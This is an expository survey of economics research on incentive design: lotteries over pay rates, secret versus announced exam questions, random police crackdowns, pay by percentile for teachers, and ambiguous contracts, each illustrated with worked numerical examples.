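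The contract doesn't need a lottery, and a lottery would not improve balance when effort changes only the chance of a fixed bonus. Suppose an operator can divide effort unevenly, with a 90 percent chance of success at making parts and a 10 percent chance at maintenance, or evenly, with a 50 percent chance at each. If a coin flip decides which success earns the bonus, the operator has a 50 percent chance of getting it either way. If the bonus requires both successes, and they are independent, the chance is 9 percent with uneven effort and 25 percent with even effort.

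### What the lottery costs

Under linear pay, the employer's profit from a lottery is its benefit from the work, minus the cost of the operator's effort and two costs of risk. The employer bears all these costs because the fixed part of the wage must be high enough for the operator to accept the job.

One of the risk costs comes from luck and error in the measures:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,r\sigma^2\beta^2(1 + 2\rho k + k^2).$$

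The other comes from the coin toss itself:

$$\frac{1}{2r}\ln\!\left[\frac{(\lambda+1)^2(1-k)^2}{4(1-k\lambda)(\lambda-k)}\right].$$

In the example, the benefit is 0.197 and the cost of effort is 0.103. Measurement error reduces profit by 0.040 and the toss by only 0.001, which leaves a profit of 0.053. The toss has so little effect because the operator has already insured against most of its risk by working at both tasks.

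But the toss also increases the loss from measurement error. A published contract paying 0.455 for each unit of either measure would produce the same aggregate effort, and the loss from error would be only 0.017, since good luck in one measure often offsets bad luck in the other. The lottery bases the whole bonus on one measure, so it loses most of this protection. Its main disadvantage in the example is the additional loss of about 0.023 from measurement error.

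The employer can recover some of the protection by raising $k$, the share of the full rate that the losing measure earns, and adjusting $\beta$ to keep total effort the same. But a higher $k$ also makes the operator's effort less even, which lowers the benefit and raises the cost of the toss. Proposition 3 of the paper shows that the best $k$ is lower, making the two formulas differ more, when the employer needs balance more, when it wants less total effort, or when the errors are small or highly correlated. The same is true when operators are less risk-averse, if the product $r\sigma^2$ stays the same. In the example the best $k$ is close to zero, but $\beta = 1$ is too high. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.78 raises the profit to 0.061.

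An employer earns 0.045 from the best published menu, the asymmetric one. Under this menu, maintenance-minded operators put about 0.11 of effort into each task, while parts-minded operators put 0.28 into parts and none into maintenance. An employer who knew each operator's type could get balanced effort from everyone and earn 0.086. Not knowing the types therefore lowers the earnings of an employer who publishes its rates by about 0.042, and the best lottery recovers roughly two-fifths of that loss.

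### When published rates win

Ederer and colleagues prove in Proposition 4 that a lottery is worse than a suitable published contract if any one of three conditions is missing: hidden information, enough risk aversion, and a strong enough need for balance. For any lottery, they construct a published contract that produces the same aggregate effort with less risk and at least as much benefit to the employer.

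If the employer knows which task an operator finds harder, it can pay more for that task. If operators find both tasks equally burdensome ($\lambda = 1$), equal published rates are enough, provided that operators, who are then indifferent, divide their effort as the employer wishes. A lottery with $k$ just below 1 would give them a reason to balance their effort at almost no extra cost.

In the example, the condition on risk aversion fails if $r$ is 0.3, because the operator does none of the harder task unless $r$ is above about 0.40. The operator then puts 0.465 into the easier task, and the employer loses about 0.003. A published rate of 0.465 on both measures would get the same effort without the lottery's added risk and earn the employer a profit of about 0.007.

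Finally, if $\delta$ is no greater than $\lambda$, specialization is the efficient way to do the job, so a scheme that discourages it is wasteful.

### When the lottery comes close to full information

Propositions 5 to 7 concern three extreme cases in which an employer using a well-chosen lottery earns almost as much as it could if it knew every operator's type. In all three, the employer earns more with the lottery than with the best published menu, as long as it would want balanced effort from operators if it knew their types.

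Proposition 5 covers operators who very slightly prefer one task to the other. Even a weak lottery makes them divide their effort almost equally, so the employer can set $k$ close to 1 and let the errors in the two measures offset each other. A published menu still fails to balance everyone's effort, however slight the preference. The table shows the employer's profit under the best rates for each scheme at different values of $\lambda$, with $r = 4$, $\sigma^2 = 0.02$, $\rho = 0$ and $\delta = 3$. For the lottery, the best rates are chosen only from those that get operators to do some of both tasks.

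| Burden of the harder task ($\lambda$) | Best published menu | Best lottery with effort on both tasks | Types known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.062 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| 1.2 | 0.045 | 0.061 | 0.086 |
| 1.5 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 1.8 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.048 |

The lottery is most useful when operators' preference for one task is strong enough to undermine published rates but too weak to make balance expensive. At $\lambda = 1.8$, a lottery that gets operators to do both tasks earns only half as much as a menu that lets everyone specialize.

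In Proposition 6, operators become extremely risk-averse while the measures become more accurate, with $r\sigma^2$ held constant. This doesn't change the profit from published schemes, because their risk cost depends only on that product. The lottery earns more because the operators insure themselves more fully. In the example, doubling $r$ to 8 and halving the variance to 0.01 raises the lottery's profit from 0.061 to 0.068 and leaves the published menu's profit at 0.045.

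The assumption about accuracy matters. If operators become more risk-averse but the measures do not improve, errors reduce profit more under every scheme, and eventually the lottery loses more than the published menu. With the variance fixed at 0.02, profits are almost equal at $r = 20$, at 0.033 for the lottery and 0.032 for the published menu. At $r = 40$ the published menu earns more, 0.024 against 0.019. An employer therefore cannot conclude that a lottery suits its staff just because they are very cautious.

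Proposition 7 applies when the errors are tiny or almost perfectly correlated. Averaging the two measures then does little to reduce risk, so the employer can set $k$ close to $-1$ and get nearly equal effort from everyone. In the example with no errors, the lottery earns a profit of almost 0.103 and the best published menu earns 0.049. But this scheme is hard to imagine in a real workplace. It fines operators nearly as much for each unit of the losing measure as it pays for each unit of the winning one, and as $k$ approaches $-1$, both rates have to become enormous to keep people working.

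Between these extremes, Ederer and colleagues compared the schemes numerically. The lottery did best when the employer's need for balance was fairly strong and the operators' preference between tasks was fairly weak. It was the best scheme over a wider range when risk aversion was higher, with $r\sigma^2$ held constant, or when the errors were more highly correlated. In both cases, it mainly displaced the asymmetric menu.

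In the example, the lottery is worthwhile once $\delta$ exceeds about 1.6. With $\delta = 3$, $\lambda$ must also be below about 1.5 and, if $r\sigma^2$ stays at 0.08, $r$ must be above about 1.4. Operators start to do some of the harder task under the simple lottery at an $r$ of only 0.40, so a lottery can get some effort on both tasks without being worthwhile.

### Drawing from many tasks

In the many-task version of the model, which Ederer and colleagues give in an appendix, each of $n$ tasks is equally likely to be the one that a given operator dislikes. The disliked task is $\lambda$ times as burdensome as any of the others. The employer draws $\kappa$ tasks at random and pays a rate of $\beta$ on each of them. If operators do some of everything, they put less into the disliked task than into each of the others, by

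$$\frac{1}{r\beta}\ln\!\left[\frac{\lambda(n-\kappa)}{n-1-(\kappa-1)\lambda}\right].$$

Suppose there are ten tasks, $\lambda$ is 1.2, and the errors are uncorrelated. Drawing five tasks instead of one, with total effort held constant, cuts the cost of measurement error to a fifth but makes the gap in effort almost ten times as wide. If the employer draws nine, operators neglect the task they dislike however risk-averse they are, because even when that task is drawn, so are eight of the other nine. An operator who does one unit less of the disliked task can do 1.2 units more, spread evenly over the others, and will be paid for about 1.07 of them.

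The best number of tasks to draw varies in the same way as the best $k$. For example, it is smaller when the employer needs more balance and larger when independent errors make averaging more valuable. The model leaves out the cost of measurement, which would be another reason to draw only a few tasks.

### When risk aversion removes the benefit of opacity

In *Opaque Contracts*, Haupt and Hitzig (2023) show that the value of opacity to the principal falls to zero as agents become more and more risk-averse. This looks like the opposite conclusion about risk aversion, but the principal in their model has a different reason to be opaque.

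In the paper's main example, a firm has two divisions of equal size, and a dollar of bonus costs it four times as much in one as in the other. If the firm tells each division its own bonus, its best offer is 1/3 in the expensive division and 4/3 in the cheap one, for a profit of about 0.58. It can instead truthfully tell all employees that, if they meet their targets, half of them will receive 1/4 and half will receive 2, without mentioning that the smaller bonus always goes to the expensive division. Everyone then works equally hard because each employee sees an even chance of the larger bonus, and profit rises to about 0.60. If the employees did not mind risk, the best announcements would raise profit from 0.625 to 1.

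The firm gains because employees in the expensive division expect more than they will get. Employees exert only one kind of effort, so they cannot protect themselves by balancing tasks, and uncertainty about the bonus makes it less attractive. The firm also knows which division each employee belongs to, whereas the employer in the two-task model needs a lottery because it does not know each operator's type. Haupt and Hitzig assume that employees take the announcement at face value rather than trying to work out who will get which bonus.

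The proof again uses the certainty equivalent. An extremely risk-averse employee values a gamble at hardly more than its worst outcome. The firm can therefore tell employees exactly what they will receive, add a very small payment where necessary, and get the same effort as before. As risk aversion grows, the extra payment shrinks to zero, and so does the advantage of opacity.

The firm can make this substitution because Haupt and Hitzig let pay depend on results in any way. If the employer in the two-task model had the same freedom, it could replace its lottery with a published payment based on the weaker measure, and very risk-averse operators would balance their effort just as well. Ederer and colleagues get the opposite result because their operators can reduce risk by doing both tasks and their employer can publish only linear rates.

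## When is it better to announce exactly what will be tested?

A lottery over pay rates affects only people who dislike risk. Secrecy can also influence people who don't mind risk, if the principal can check only a small part of what they do. Lazear studied this case in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), an early version of the 2006 article, and found that secrecy sometimes makes behavior worse. An examiner with only ten questions can spread a weak incentive over the whole syllabus by keeping them secret, or concentrate a strong one on part of it by announcing what will be tested.

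### Speeding and tax fraud

Suppose a city has $Z$ miles of road and $G$ police officers, each of whom can patrol one mile. Speeding is worth $V$ per mile to a driver, and the fine is $K$. If the city keeps the officers' positions secret, the chance of meeting one on any given mile is $G/Z$, so speeding there costs $KG/Z$ on average. Drivers who care only about averages will speed on every mile if this is less than $V$ and obey the limit everywhere if it is more.

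If the city announces where the officers are and $K$ is greater than $V$, drivers obey the limit on those $G$ miles and speed on all the others.

For example, suppose a road is 100 miles long, each officer covers one mile, the fine for speeding is \$200, and drivers gain \$50 for each mile they speed. With 30 hidden officers, speeding would cost an average of \$60 a mile in fines, so nobody speeds. Announcing the officers' positions would let drivers speed on the other 70 miles. With 10 hidden officers, the average fine is only \$20 a mile, so everyone speeds everywhere, and announcing the positions would prevent speeding on 10 miles. Announcing is therefore better when there are fewer than $VZ/K$ officers, which is 25 in this example.

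The city can do better still by announcing a 39-mile stretch and hiding 10 officers somewhere along it. Speeding there then costs an average of about \$51 a mile, just enough to stop it. The California Highway Patrol did something similar on the July 4 weekend of 2004, when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers along the 250 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and Nevada.

Tax audits work the same way, except that the authority may also care about revenue. Suppose a tax return has 20 deductions, and cheating on each one saves \$100. The authority can audit two of them, and the penalty for a false one is \$300, including the tax owed. If it keeps its choice secret, cheating costs an average of \$30 per deduction, so taxpayers cheat on all 20 and pay \$600 in penalties. If it announces which two it will audit, they pay the \$200 they owe on those and cheat on the other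 18. A principal who keeps the fines may therefore prefer secrecy even when it leads to more cheating.

### How much of the syllabus should be open to testing?

In the exam version of the model, $n$ topics replace the miles of road, and $m$ questions, each on a different topic, replace the police. $V$ is now the effort it takes a student to learn a topic, and $K$ is the student's loss from being unable to answer a question, such as a lower chance of getting into a good college. Lazear treats $K$ as fixed by the outside world.

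The examiner chooses $q$, the share of topics that may come up. Setting $q = m/n$ amounts to announcing the questions, and setting $q = 1$ rules nothing out. The expected penalty for not knowing an eligible topic is

$$X = \frac{Km}{qn},$$

and a student learns the topic if $V$ is less than $X$. Unlike the operator in the two-task model, the student decides about each topic separately, and time spent on one does not make another more burdensome. A small expected penalty can therefore get students to learn the whole syllabus if every topic is easy enough, even if they don't mind risk.

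In practice, some topics are harder than others, and some students find all of them harder. Let $j(V)$ be the density of learning costs over all topics and students, $J(X)$ the share of those costs below $X$, and $\gamma$ the value to society of a student's learning one topic. The social cost per topic is the value lost on topics that students skip, plus the cost of learning the others:

$$S(X) = \gamma\,[1 - J(X)] + \int_0^X V\,j(V)\,dV.$$

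(Lazear's version is lower by a constant, which makes no difference to the choice.) Students learn nothing about excluded topics, so the total is

$$n\,[\,q\,S(X) + (1-q)\,S(0)\,].$$

The average expected penalty over the whole syllabus is $Km/n$ for any $q$, so the examiner cannot change it. Under full secrecy, every topic carries this penalty. Under partial disclosure, some topics carry no penalty and the rest carry a larger one. On a graph of $S$ against $X$, the average social cost under partial disclosure lies on the straight line between the points for those two penalties.

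If the curve is convex, meaning that it sags below any such line, splitting the topics raises the social cost and full secrecy is best. If the curve is concave, so that it bulges above the line, splitting them lowers the cost and the examiner should announce the exact questions. Often the curve bulges at first and sags later, because a few topics are very easy, a few are very hard, and most lie in between. The best policy may then be a middle course, at which

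$$S(0) - S(X) = -X\,S'(X).$$

The left side is the gain from making one more topic eligible, and the right side is the loss from reducing the penalty on all the topics already eligible.

The curvature depends on how many topics lie just beyond the current penalty:

$$S''(X) = j(X) - (\gamma - X)\,j'(X).$$

If the density $j$ rises steeply, each increase in the penalty gets students to learn more new topics than the last one did, so it is better to concentrate the penalty on a few topics. If the density is flat or falling, the first small penalty has the largest effect, so it is better to spread the penalty out.

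### A worked example

Lazear considers an exam that tests $m = 10$ of $n = 100$ topics, with $\gamma = 2$ and a penalty of $K = 0.5$ for each tested topic a student hasn't learned. The cost of learning a topic, $V$, ranges from 0 to 1. Most topics are hard to learn if the density of $V$ is $2V$, and most are easy if it is $2 - 2V$. The expected penalty for not learning a topic is 0.5 for each of the ten tested topics if the examiner announces them, or 0.05 for each of the 100 topics if the examiner announces nothing.

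| Topics | Questions | Topics learned, of 100 | Correct answers, of 10 | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hard | Announced | 2.5 | 2.5 | 195.8 |
| Mostly hard | Secret | 0.25 | 0.025 | 199.5 |
| Mostly easy | Announced | 7.5 | 7.5 | 186.7 |
| Mostly easy | Secret | 9.75 | 0.975 | 180.7 |

When most topics are hard, a quarter of them take less than 0.5 units of effort to learn, but only one in 400 takes less than 0.05, so secrecy leaves students with almost no reason to study. When most topics are easy, nearly a tenth take less than 0.05. Students then learn more under secrecy, because nearly a tenth of the whole syllabus is more than three-quarters of ten announced topics.

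In the second case, students who know the questions learn less than students who don't, but they score higher on the test. They answer 7.5 out of 10 questions correctly, compared with about one out of 10. A school that judged the two policies by exam results would always choose to announce the questions.

Students learn very little in any of these cases, because the penalty for a wrong answer is only a quarter of what a topic is worth. Suppose most topics are hard but the penalty is 5. If the examiner announces the ten questions, students learn those ten topics and the total social cost is 186.7. If the examiner keeps the questions fully secret, students learn 25 topics and the cost falls to 158.3. If the examiner announces that the questions will come from a particular 50 topics, the expected penalty on each topic is 1, students learn all 50, and the cost falls further, to 133.3.

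### Do weaker students need announced tests?

Lazear concluded that students who find learning costly should know what is on the test, while stronger students should face less predictable tests. Teachers often give young children the ten words for Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the general subject of an exam. Lazear also used the argument to defend No Child Left Behind, the American school law of 2001, because its tests had serious consequences mainly for schools with poor results. These examples fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, since there are other reasons to give young children a short list.

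A single exam cannot suit everyone in a class split evenly between weak students, who find most topics hard, and strong students, who find most topics easy. With Lazear's original penalty of 0.5, students learn five topics on average whether or not the examiner announces the questions. Keeping the questions secret lowers the average social cost slightly, from 191.3 to 190.1, because students learn easier topics. But the weak students learn a tenth as much as they would from an announced test, and the strong students get all the benefit.

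The case for announcing also depends on the stakes being low. With a penalty of 5, full secrecy was already better than full disclosure for students who found most topics hard. If a school could choose any penalty, it could keep the whole exam secret and set

$$K = \frac{\gamma n}{m},$$

which is 20 in the example. The expected penalty on every topic would then equal the topic's value to society, and weak and strong students alike would learn everything worth learning. Lazear derives this rule for a school that fines teachers for their students' wrong answers. But few schools could impose a penalty 40 times as large as the original one, and Lazear points out that higher stakes give people more reason to find out what the test will contain.

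The model also assumes that learning one topic does not make another easier or harder to learn. Lazear acknowledges that this is unrealistic. Students get tired and can absorb only so much at once, which reduces the benefit of making them study everything. Classmates also influence one another, and knowing algebra makes calculus easier.

When learning one topic makes another easier, announcing the questions can be a mistake even for students who find each topic hard. Suppose an exam has two topics and one question, the penalty for not knowing the answer is 0.9, and learning either topic alone takes 0.6 units of effort. If the topics are independent, a student who doesn't know which one will come up learns neither, because learning one reduces the expected penalty by only 0.45. Announcing the question gets the student to learn one. Now suppose the topics are related, so that learning both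 takes only 0.8. A student who doesn't know the question will learn both, since the effort is less than the 0.9 penalty for learning neither. If the examiner announces the question, the student learns only one. Lazear's advice is therefore more convincing for lists of separate facts, such as spellings, than for subjects like mathematics.

### Random crackdowns

Lazear's examiner treats all eligible topics alike and never tests the others. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) let police check each group of people as often as they like. They define a crackdown as a publicized increase in checks on a group that is no more likely to break the law than anyone else.

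In one example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check only 50 people. If they choose at random, each would-be criminal has an even chance of escaping, so all 50 commit crimes. Half the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, and eye color is unrelated to criminality. If the police instead announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else, only the 25 blue-eyed would-be criminals commit crimes.

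Eeckhout and colleagues prove that police who want to minimize crime never need more than two levels of checking. This is because, as in the exam problem, mixing two levels gives a point on a straight line between two points of the crime curve, and a third level cannot lower that line further. But the lower level need not be zero, so Lazear's scheme is generally not the best. An examiner could tell students that part of the syllabus is less likely to come up, without ruling it out.

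A crackdown works only if people know about it and cannot easily avoid it. Drivers might avoid a crackdown on one road by taking another, whereas they could not avoid one that targeted people by eye color. In the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where Eeckhout and colleagues obtained police records for 2000 to 2003, avoiding the highways meant taking slow country roads with traffic lights.

The Belgian police announced radar checks in newspapers, on the radio and online. Each announcement named one of five sections of highway and a six-hour period, but not the direction or the exact spot. The police usually hid the radar. They planned the announcements at least a month ahead and rotated them among the roads. The police did not keep the fines, so they had no financial reason to encourage speeding. Their budget limited the number of tickets they could issue.

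On two major highways, the A10 and the A14, an announcement raised a driver's estimated chance of passing a radar from between 1 and 2 percent to between 20 and 24 percent. After adjusting for traffic, time of day and similar factors, Eeckhout and colleagues estimated that announcements reduced the share of drivers speeding by 5 to 15.5 percent on the A10 and by 8 to 10 percent on the A14. On a smaller highway, the R4, the estimated reduction was 2 to 4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Some drivers slowed down, but more than four-fifths of those who would have been speeding still sped, even though a check had become at least 14 times as likely.

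Speeding did not fall on the other roads on days with an announcement, which suggests that drivers were responding to where the checks would be rather than to a reminder that radars exist.

The records also fit the theory's prediction that police who can afford more checks will hold more crackdowns without making each one more intense. Between 2000 and 2002, the number of tickets more than doubled, from 33,951 to 78,136. The share of possible combinations of road section and period that had an announced check rose from 1.2 to 6.2 percent, while the chance of passing a radar during an announced check stayed at roughly a quarter.

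This evidence doesn't establish that announcing checks led to less speeding overall than spreading them evenly would have. That depends on how drivers would behave at levels of checking between the two the police used, which the records don't cover. Eeckhout and colleagues infer that crackdowns were the best policy partly from police behavior that matched the theory's predictions.

### Why real examinations stay predictable

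Lazear's examiner can choose any level of secrecy, but real examiners often have to reuse questions and formats to compare scores from different years. Barlevy and Neal (2011) describe in *Pay for Percentile* how this reuse makes tests predictable.

Suppose the average score on a mathematics test falls from 70 to 65. The students may know less than last year's, or the questions may be harder. To find out which, the testing agency can include some of last year's questions. If both groups do equally well on those, the new questions are probably harder, and the agency can adjust the scores. This adjustment is called equating. It is less reliable if the two tests share few questions, but the more they share, the more teachers can learn about next year's test from this year's.

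Some agencies equate tests by giving different versions to random groups of students in the same year. This doesn't solve the problem either, because if an agency reuses those versions, teachers will know that their students will get one of them.

Daniel Koretz, a Harvard education researcher whom Lazear cites, gave the example of a test that always used regular polygons, never irregular ones. Irregular polygons are no harder to test, but teachers who notice the pattern can safely leave them out. A test's format can also affect teaching. Barlevy and Neal mention teachers in Arizona who assigned only the kind of math story problem that appeared on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. In two school districts, teachers stopped asking students to write their own compositions and had them look for mistakes in prepared passages instead. Such practice may raise scores on that one test without improving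 students' writing.

Equating also lets people manipulate results, because outsiders can hardly tell whether an agency has done it properly. Neal (2011) suggests in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education* that this may have undermined a bonus program in New York City. In 2008–09, 135 of the 152 schools in the program earned the maximum bonus of \$3,000 per teacher, despite little evidence that students had learned more. Many people believed that the state's tests had become easier and that the scoring had not accounted for it. If so, the bonuses were in effect a general pay raise.

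### Paying teachers by rank

Barlevy and Neal propose paying teachers according to how their students rank, which removes the need to compare scores across years. At the start of the year, the school authority groups each student with others in the system at the same level of achievement and in similar classes. They all take the same test at the end of the year, and each student receives a percentile rank within the group. A teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of these ranks. For example, if a student does better than 60 percent of comparable students, the teacher earns 60 percent of the maximum bonus for that student.

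If teachers are paid by their students' rank, a harder test may lower everyone's score, but it does not change teachers' pay if the students stay in the same order. The authority can therefore write a new test every year, with no repeated questions and no fixed format. Teachers who cannot predict the test have less reason to drill students for it and more reason to teach the subject. Pay by rank would not discourage drilling if the authority kept using the same kind of test, since teachers could still raise their students' ranks by preparing them for it.

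Barlevy and Neal also show how large the bonus should be. Take two equally good teachers, each with a student who started the year at the same level. If both teachers work equally hard, luck decides which student scores higher. Let $h(0)$ be the amount by which one extra hour of teaching would raise a teacher's chance of winning this contest, and let $R$ be the value to society of that hour for one student. The prize for winning should be

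$$\frac{R}{h(0)}.$$

If an hour is worth \$2 per student to society and raises the chance of winning by half a percentage point, the prize should be \$400, so that an extra hour earns the teacher an average of \$2 per student. When a teacher competes against many others, \$400 is the maximum bonus for each student, and the teacher receives a share of it equal to the student's percentile.

This scheme has an equilibrium in which every teacher puts in the efficient amount of effort, but only if luck plays a large enough part. If luck played almost no part, a little extra work would nearly guarantee a win, so $h(0)$ would be very large and the prize very small. A teacher might then do better to save the effort and accept losing. The authority would also have trouble measuring $h(0)$. To estimate it, Barlevy and Neal suggest giving randomly chosen students a few extra lessons and seeing how much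 more often they beat their peers.

The comparison must also be fair. Teachers should compete against others with similar students, experience and resources, which is easier to arrange across a whole state than in a small district. If teachers privately know they are better or worse than their rivals, they all put in less than the efficient amount of effort, although a larger bonus may help. Competition within a school could also discourage colleagues from helping one another.

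Ranks cannot show whether students as a whole are learning more than they did ten years ago. To measure this, Barlevy and Neal recommend a separate test with repeated questions, given to a random sample of schools, with no rewards or penalties. Teachers would gain nothing by preparing students for it, so its predictability would do little harm. But universities and employers may still need to compare people who took their exams in different years, and a test given only to a sample of schools cannot provide the individual scores they would need.

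The scheme doesn't prevent outright cheating, and it gives teachers no reward for encouraging curiosity or other qualities that the test doesn't measure. It also doesn't resolve Lazear's question of whether to announce some topics in advance, because Barlevy and Neal's model does not divide the syllabus into topics. If the bonus is too small to make teachers cover a long and difficult syllabus, it may still be worth announcing which part the new test will cover.

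*Pay by Design* describes a randomized trial in 216 schools in western China that compared pay by percentile with simpler bonuses based on a class's average score or its average gain over the year. Teachers paid by percentile got better results, and students across the class benefited. This is good evidence that teachers respond to a fairly complex ranking scheme. But the trial compared ways of turning test results into pay, so it does not show whether changing the form of the test every year would reduce drilling.

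## Does it matter whether the odds are stated, unstated or left to judgement?

The employer in the two-task model promises before the work begins to choose the measure by a fair coin toss, and keeps to the result. Many employers make no such promise. They choose the measure privately, choose it after seeing the figures, leave the odds unstated, or judge the work by impression. Operators may still balance their effort, but that depends largely on what the employer gains by choosing one measure over the other.

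### Choosing without a promise

Suppose the employer picks the measure while the operator is working, without having announced any odds. Ederer and colleagues call this interim randomization and prove that it leads to the same efforts as the promised toss. To pay as little as possible, the employer would reward whichever measure it expected to be lower. But half of the operators favor parts, the other half favor maintenance, and the two groups' efforts mirror each other. The employer therefore expects the same result on both measures, so neither choice saves it money and it is willing to toss a fair coin.

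Operators cannot reasonably expect anything else. If they all thought parts would probably count, they would shift effort toward parts. The employer would then save money by rewarding maintenance instead, so their expectation would be wrong.

This result depends on the two groups being equally large. If 70 percent of operators favored parts, the employer would expect more parts than maintenance under a fair toss, and would do better to reward maintenance every time. Without a promise, the odds would have to favor maintenance enough that the employer expected the same result on both.

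### Choosing after the results are in

Under ex post discretion, the employer sees both measures before choosing between the two formulas, so it will choose the cheaper one. The operator still wants to insure against a bad outcome, and now has another reason to balance effort across the tasks, because working harder on one makes it less likely to be the one rewarded. In the earlier example, with $\lambda = 1.2$, $r = 4$, $\beta = 1$, $k = 0$ and uncorrelated errors of variance 0.02, an operator who put all 0.455 units of effort into the easier task would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing it rewarded.

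In their 2014 version, Ederer and colleagues show that total burden is the same as under the toss, and that the gap $d$ between the two efforts satisfies

$$\exp[r\beta(1-k)d]\;\frac{\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{d}{\theta}+\dfrac{r\beta\theta(1-k)}{2}\right)}{\Phi\!\left(-\dfrac{d}{\theta}+\dfrac{r\beta\theta(1-k)}{2}\right)}=\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\theta = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. Under the promised toss, the same equation holds without the fraction on the left. That fraction is greater than 1 whenever the efforts are unequal, so discretion always produces a smaller gap.

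In the example, the operator puts 0.217 into the easier task and 0.198 into the harder one, compared with 0.231 and 0.186 under the toss. The cost of risk falls from 0.041 to 0.028, because the lower of two noisy measures varies less than either alone. The employer's profit rises from 0.053 to 0.071. Ederer and colleagues prove that discretion is never worse for the employer than a toss at the same rates, provided operators do some of both tasks and $\delta$ is at least $\lambda$.

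Accurate measures matter more here than under the toss, where the errors do not affect the gap. If which measure comes out lower depends largely on luck, the operator has less influence over the employer's choice. Quadrupling the variance of the errors widens the gap from 0.019 to 0.031.

An operator who doubts that the employer will toss the coin honestly therefore still has good reason to aim for balance. If the employer secretly waits for the figures and picks the cheaper formula, balance is even more valuable to the operator than under an honest toss.

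Discretion also works in MacDonald and Marx's model, where tasks either succeed or fail and a lottery has no effect. If the employer can choose which task to reward after seeing the results, it will pick a failed task if there is one, so the operator earns the bonus only by succeeding at both. Ederer and colleagues point out that this reproduces MacDonald and Marx's best contract with simpler formulas and less need for commitment.

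An employer that always picks the cheaper formula is predictable. When only the chosen measure counts, the employer pays for whichever measure is lower. It could publish that rule and get the same work at the same cost. The gain over the coin toss comes from tying pay to the weaker result, which requires no secrecy.

### When the promise is essential

The employer in the two-task model does not need a promise because it is indifferent between the measures. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) describes a random scheme that would fail without a promise.

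Suppose a lead scientist employs two researchers, who each investigate a question with two possible answers. Doing the work costs a researcher \$100 and reveals the right answer, while a researcher who shirks can only guess. The scientist knows the answer to one question and cannot check the others directly, but related questions tend to have the same answer, so comparing reports gives some evidence of who has worked. The scientist wants a pay scheme that makes each researcher work without depending on the hope that the other will.

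The scientist learns more from widely spaced questions, but closely related ones make shirking easier to detect. If everyone knows who is working on what, it is best to group the team around the scientist's specialty. In an example with four researchers spread along a line of length 1, Ichihashi and colleagues find that neighbors should be about 0.16 apart when pay has to motivate them, compared with 0.22 if effort were guaranteed.

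Keeping assignments confidential removes most of this conflict. Suppose that 90 percent of the time, the scientist gives the two researchers separate, well-spaced questions and pays them nothing. The other 10 percent of the time, both get the same question, which is equally likely to be either researcher's usual one. The researcher whose usual question it is earns slightly more than \$4,000 if the two answers agree. The other researcher can tell from the unfamiliar question that it is a duplicate, and earns a separate bonus for matching the scientist's own finding. That bonus is large enough to make this researcher work whatever the other one does.

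When a researcher receives the usual question, there is about a 5 percent chance that a colleague has it too. If a colleague does, working raises the chance of agreement from one half to certainty. On average, working is therefore worth about \$105, slightly more than the \$100 cost of effort. If the scientist makes duplicates rarer and the bonus correspondingly larger, the team almost always covers the best questions, and average pay falls toward \$200 each. Publicly assigning the same two questions would cost about \$249 each, if questions are as closely related as in the four-person example.

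The researchers know the odds of a duplicate, and only the result of the draw is secret. But the scientist would much rather skip the duplicates, which waste a researcher's time and cost thousands of dollars. If the researchers suspected this, they would stop working. Ichihashi and colleagues add that the employer may not have the cash for such bonuses, assignments may leak, two people may be unable to do the same task, and people who dislike risk would put a low value on a rare, very large payment.

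### Leaving the odds unstated

*Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent who knows the possible payment formulas but not how likely each one is. The agent does not mind ordinary risk but judges each action by the formula that would pay least for it. The principal cannot fine the agent, so every payment is at least zero.

One of their examples fits a sales representative who is about to meet a customer equally likely to want product A or product B. Preparing for one product costs the representative \$100 of effort, and preparing for both costs \$300. The firm earns \$800 from a sale, but the representative makes the sale only after preparing for the product the customer wants. (The amounts here are theirs multiplied by 400.) The table shows the representative's average pay minus the cost of effort.

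| Preparation | Published: \$400 for any sale | Fair toss: \$600 for A only or for B only | Same two formulas, odds unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 |
| One product | \$100 | \$50 | −\$100 |
| Both products | \$100 | \$0 | \$0 |

The firm wants the representative to prepare for both products. The cheapest published scheme that achieves this pays \$400 for any sale and leaves the firm \$400. (As in the two-task model, the representative does what the firm prefers when indifferent.) If the firm instead announces that a fair coin toss will decide whether it pays \$600 for a sale of A or \$600 for a sale of B, the representative prepares for only one product and the firm averages \$250. If the firm announces the two formulas but not the odds, a representative who has prepared for only one product fears that the firm will pay only for the other. Preparing for both earns the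 representative an average of \$300 under either formula, just enough to cover the effort, and the firm keeps \$500.

The firm must pick a formula before the customer chooses. If it could wait, it would apply the B formula to every sale of A, and the representative would never earn anything. Before the customer chooses, both formulas cost the firm \$300 on average, so it has no reason to favor either. Dütting and colleagues build this condition into their contracts to keep the threat credible.

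By the same reasoning, a machine operator who planned for the worse of the two formulas, with $\beta = 1$ and $k = 0$, would put 0.207 into each task. The split would be perfectly balanced even if the operator were indifferent to risk.

How much a principal can gain from ambiguity depends on how many actions the agent can choose from. If there are $n$ actions and no result harms the principal, the best ambiguous contract can earn up to $n - 1$ times as much as the best published one, so there is no gain with only two actions. If some results do harm the principal, the gain has no upper limit. The agent occasionally benefits too, when ambiguity makes it worthwhile for the principal to ask for better work and pay more for it.

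Dütting and colleagues also prove that ambiguity brings no benefit if the possible formulas are ordered, meaning that of any two, one pays at least as much as the other for every result. If a firm says that commission will be either 10 or 15 percent of sales, a cautious representative plans on 10 percent, so the firm might as well announce 10 percent. Adding a base payment can change this. A choice between 10 percent of sales and \$100 plus 5 percent is not ordered, because the first pays more when sales are above \$2,000 and the second pays more when they are below it. The operator's two formulas are not ordered either, since one pays more for a good parts count and the other for a well-kept machine.

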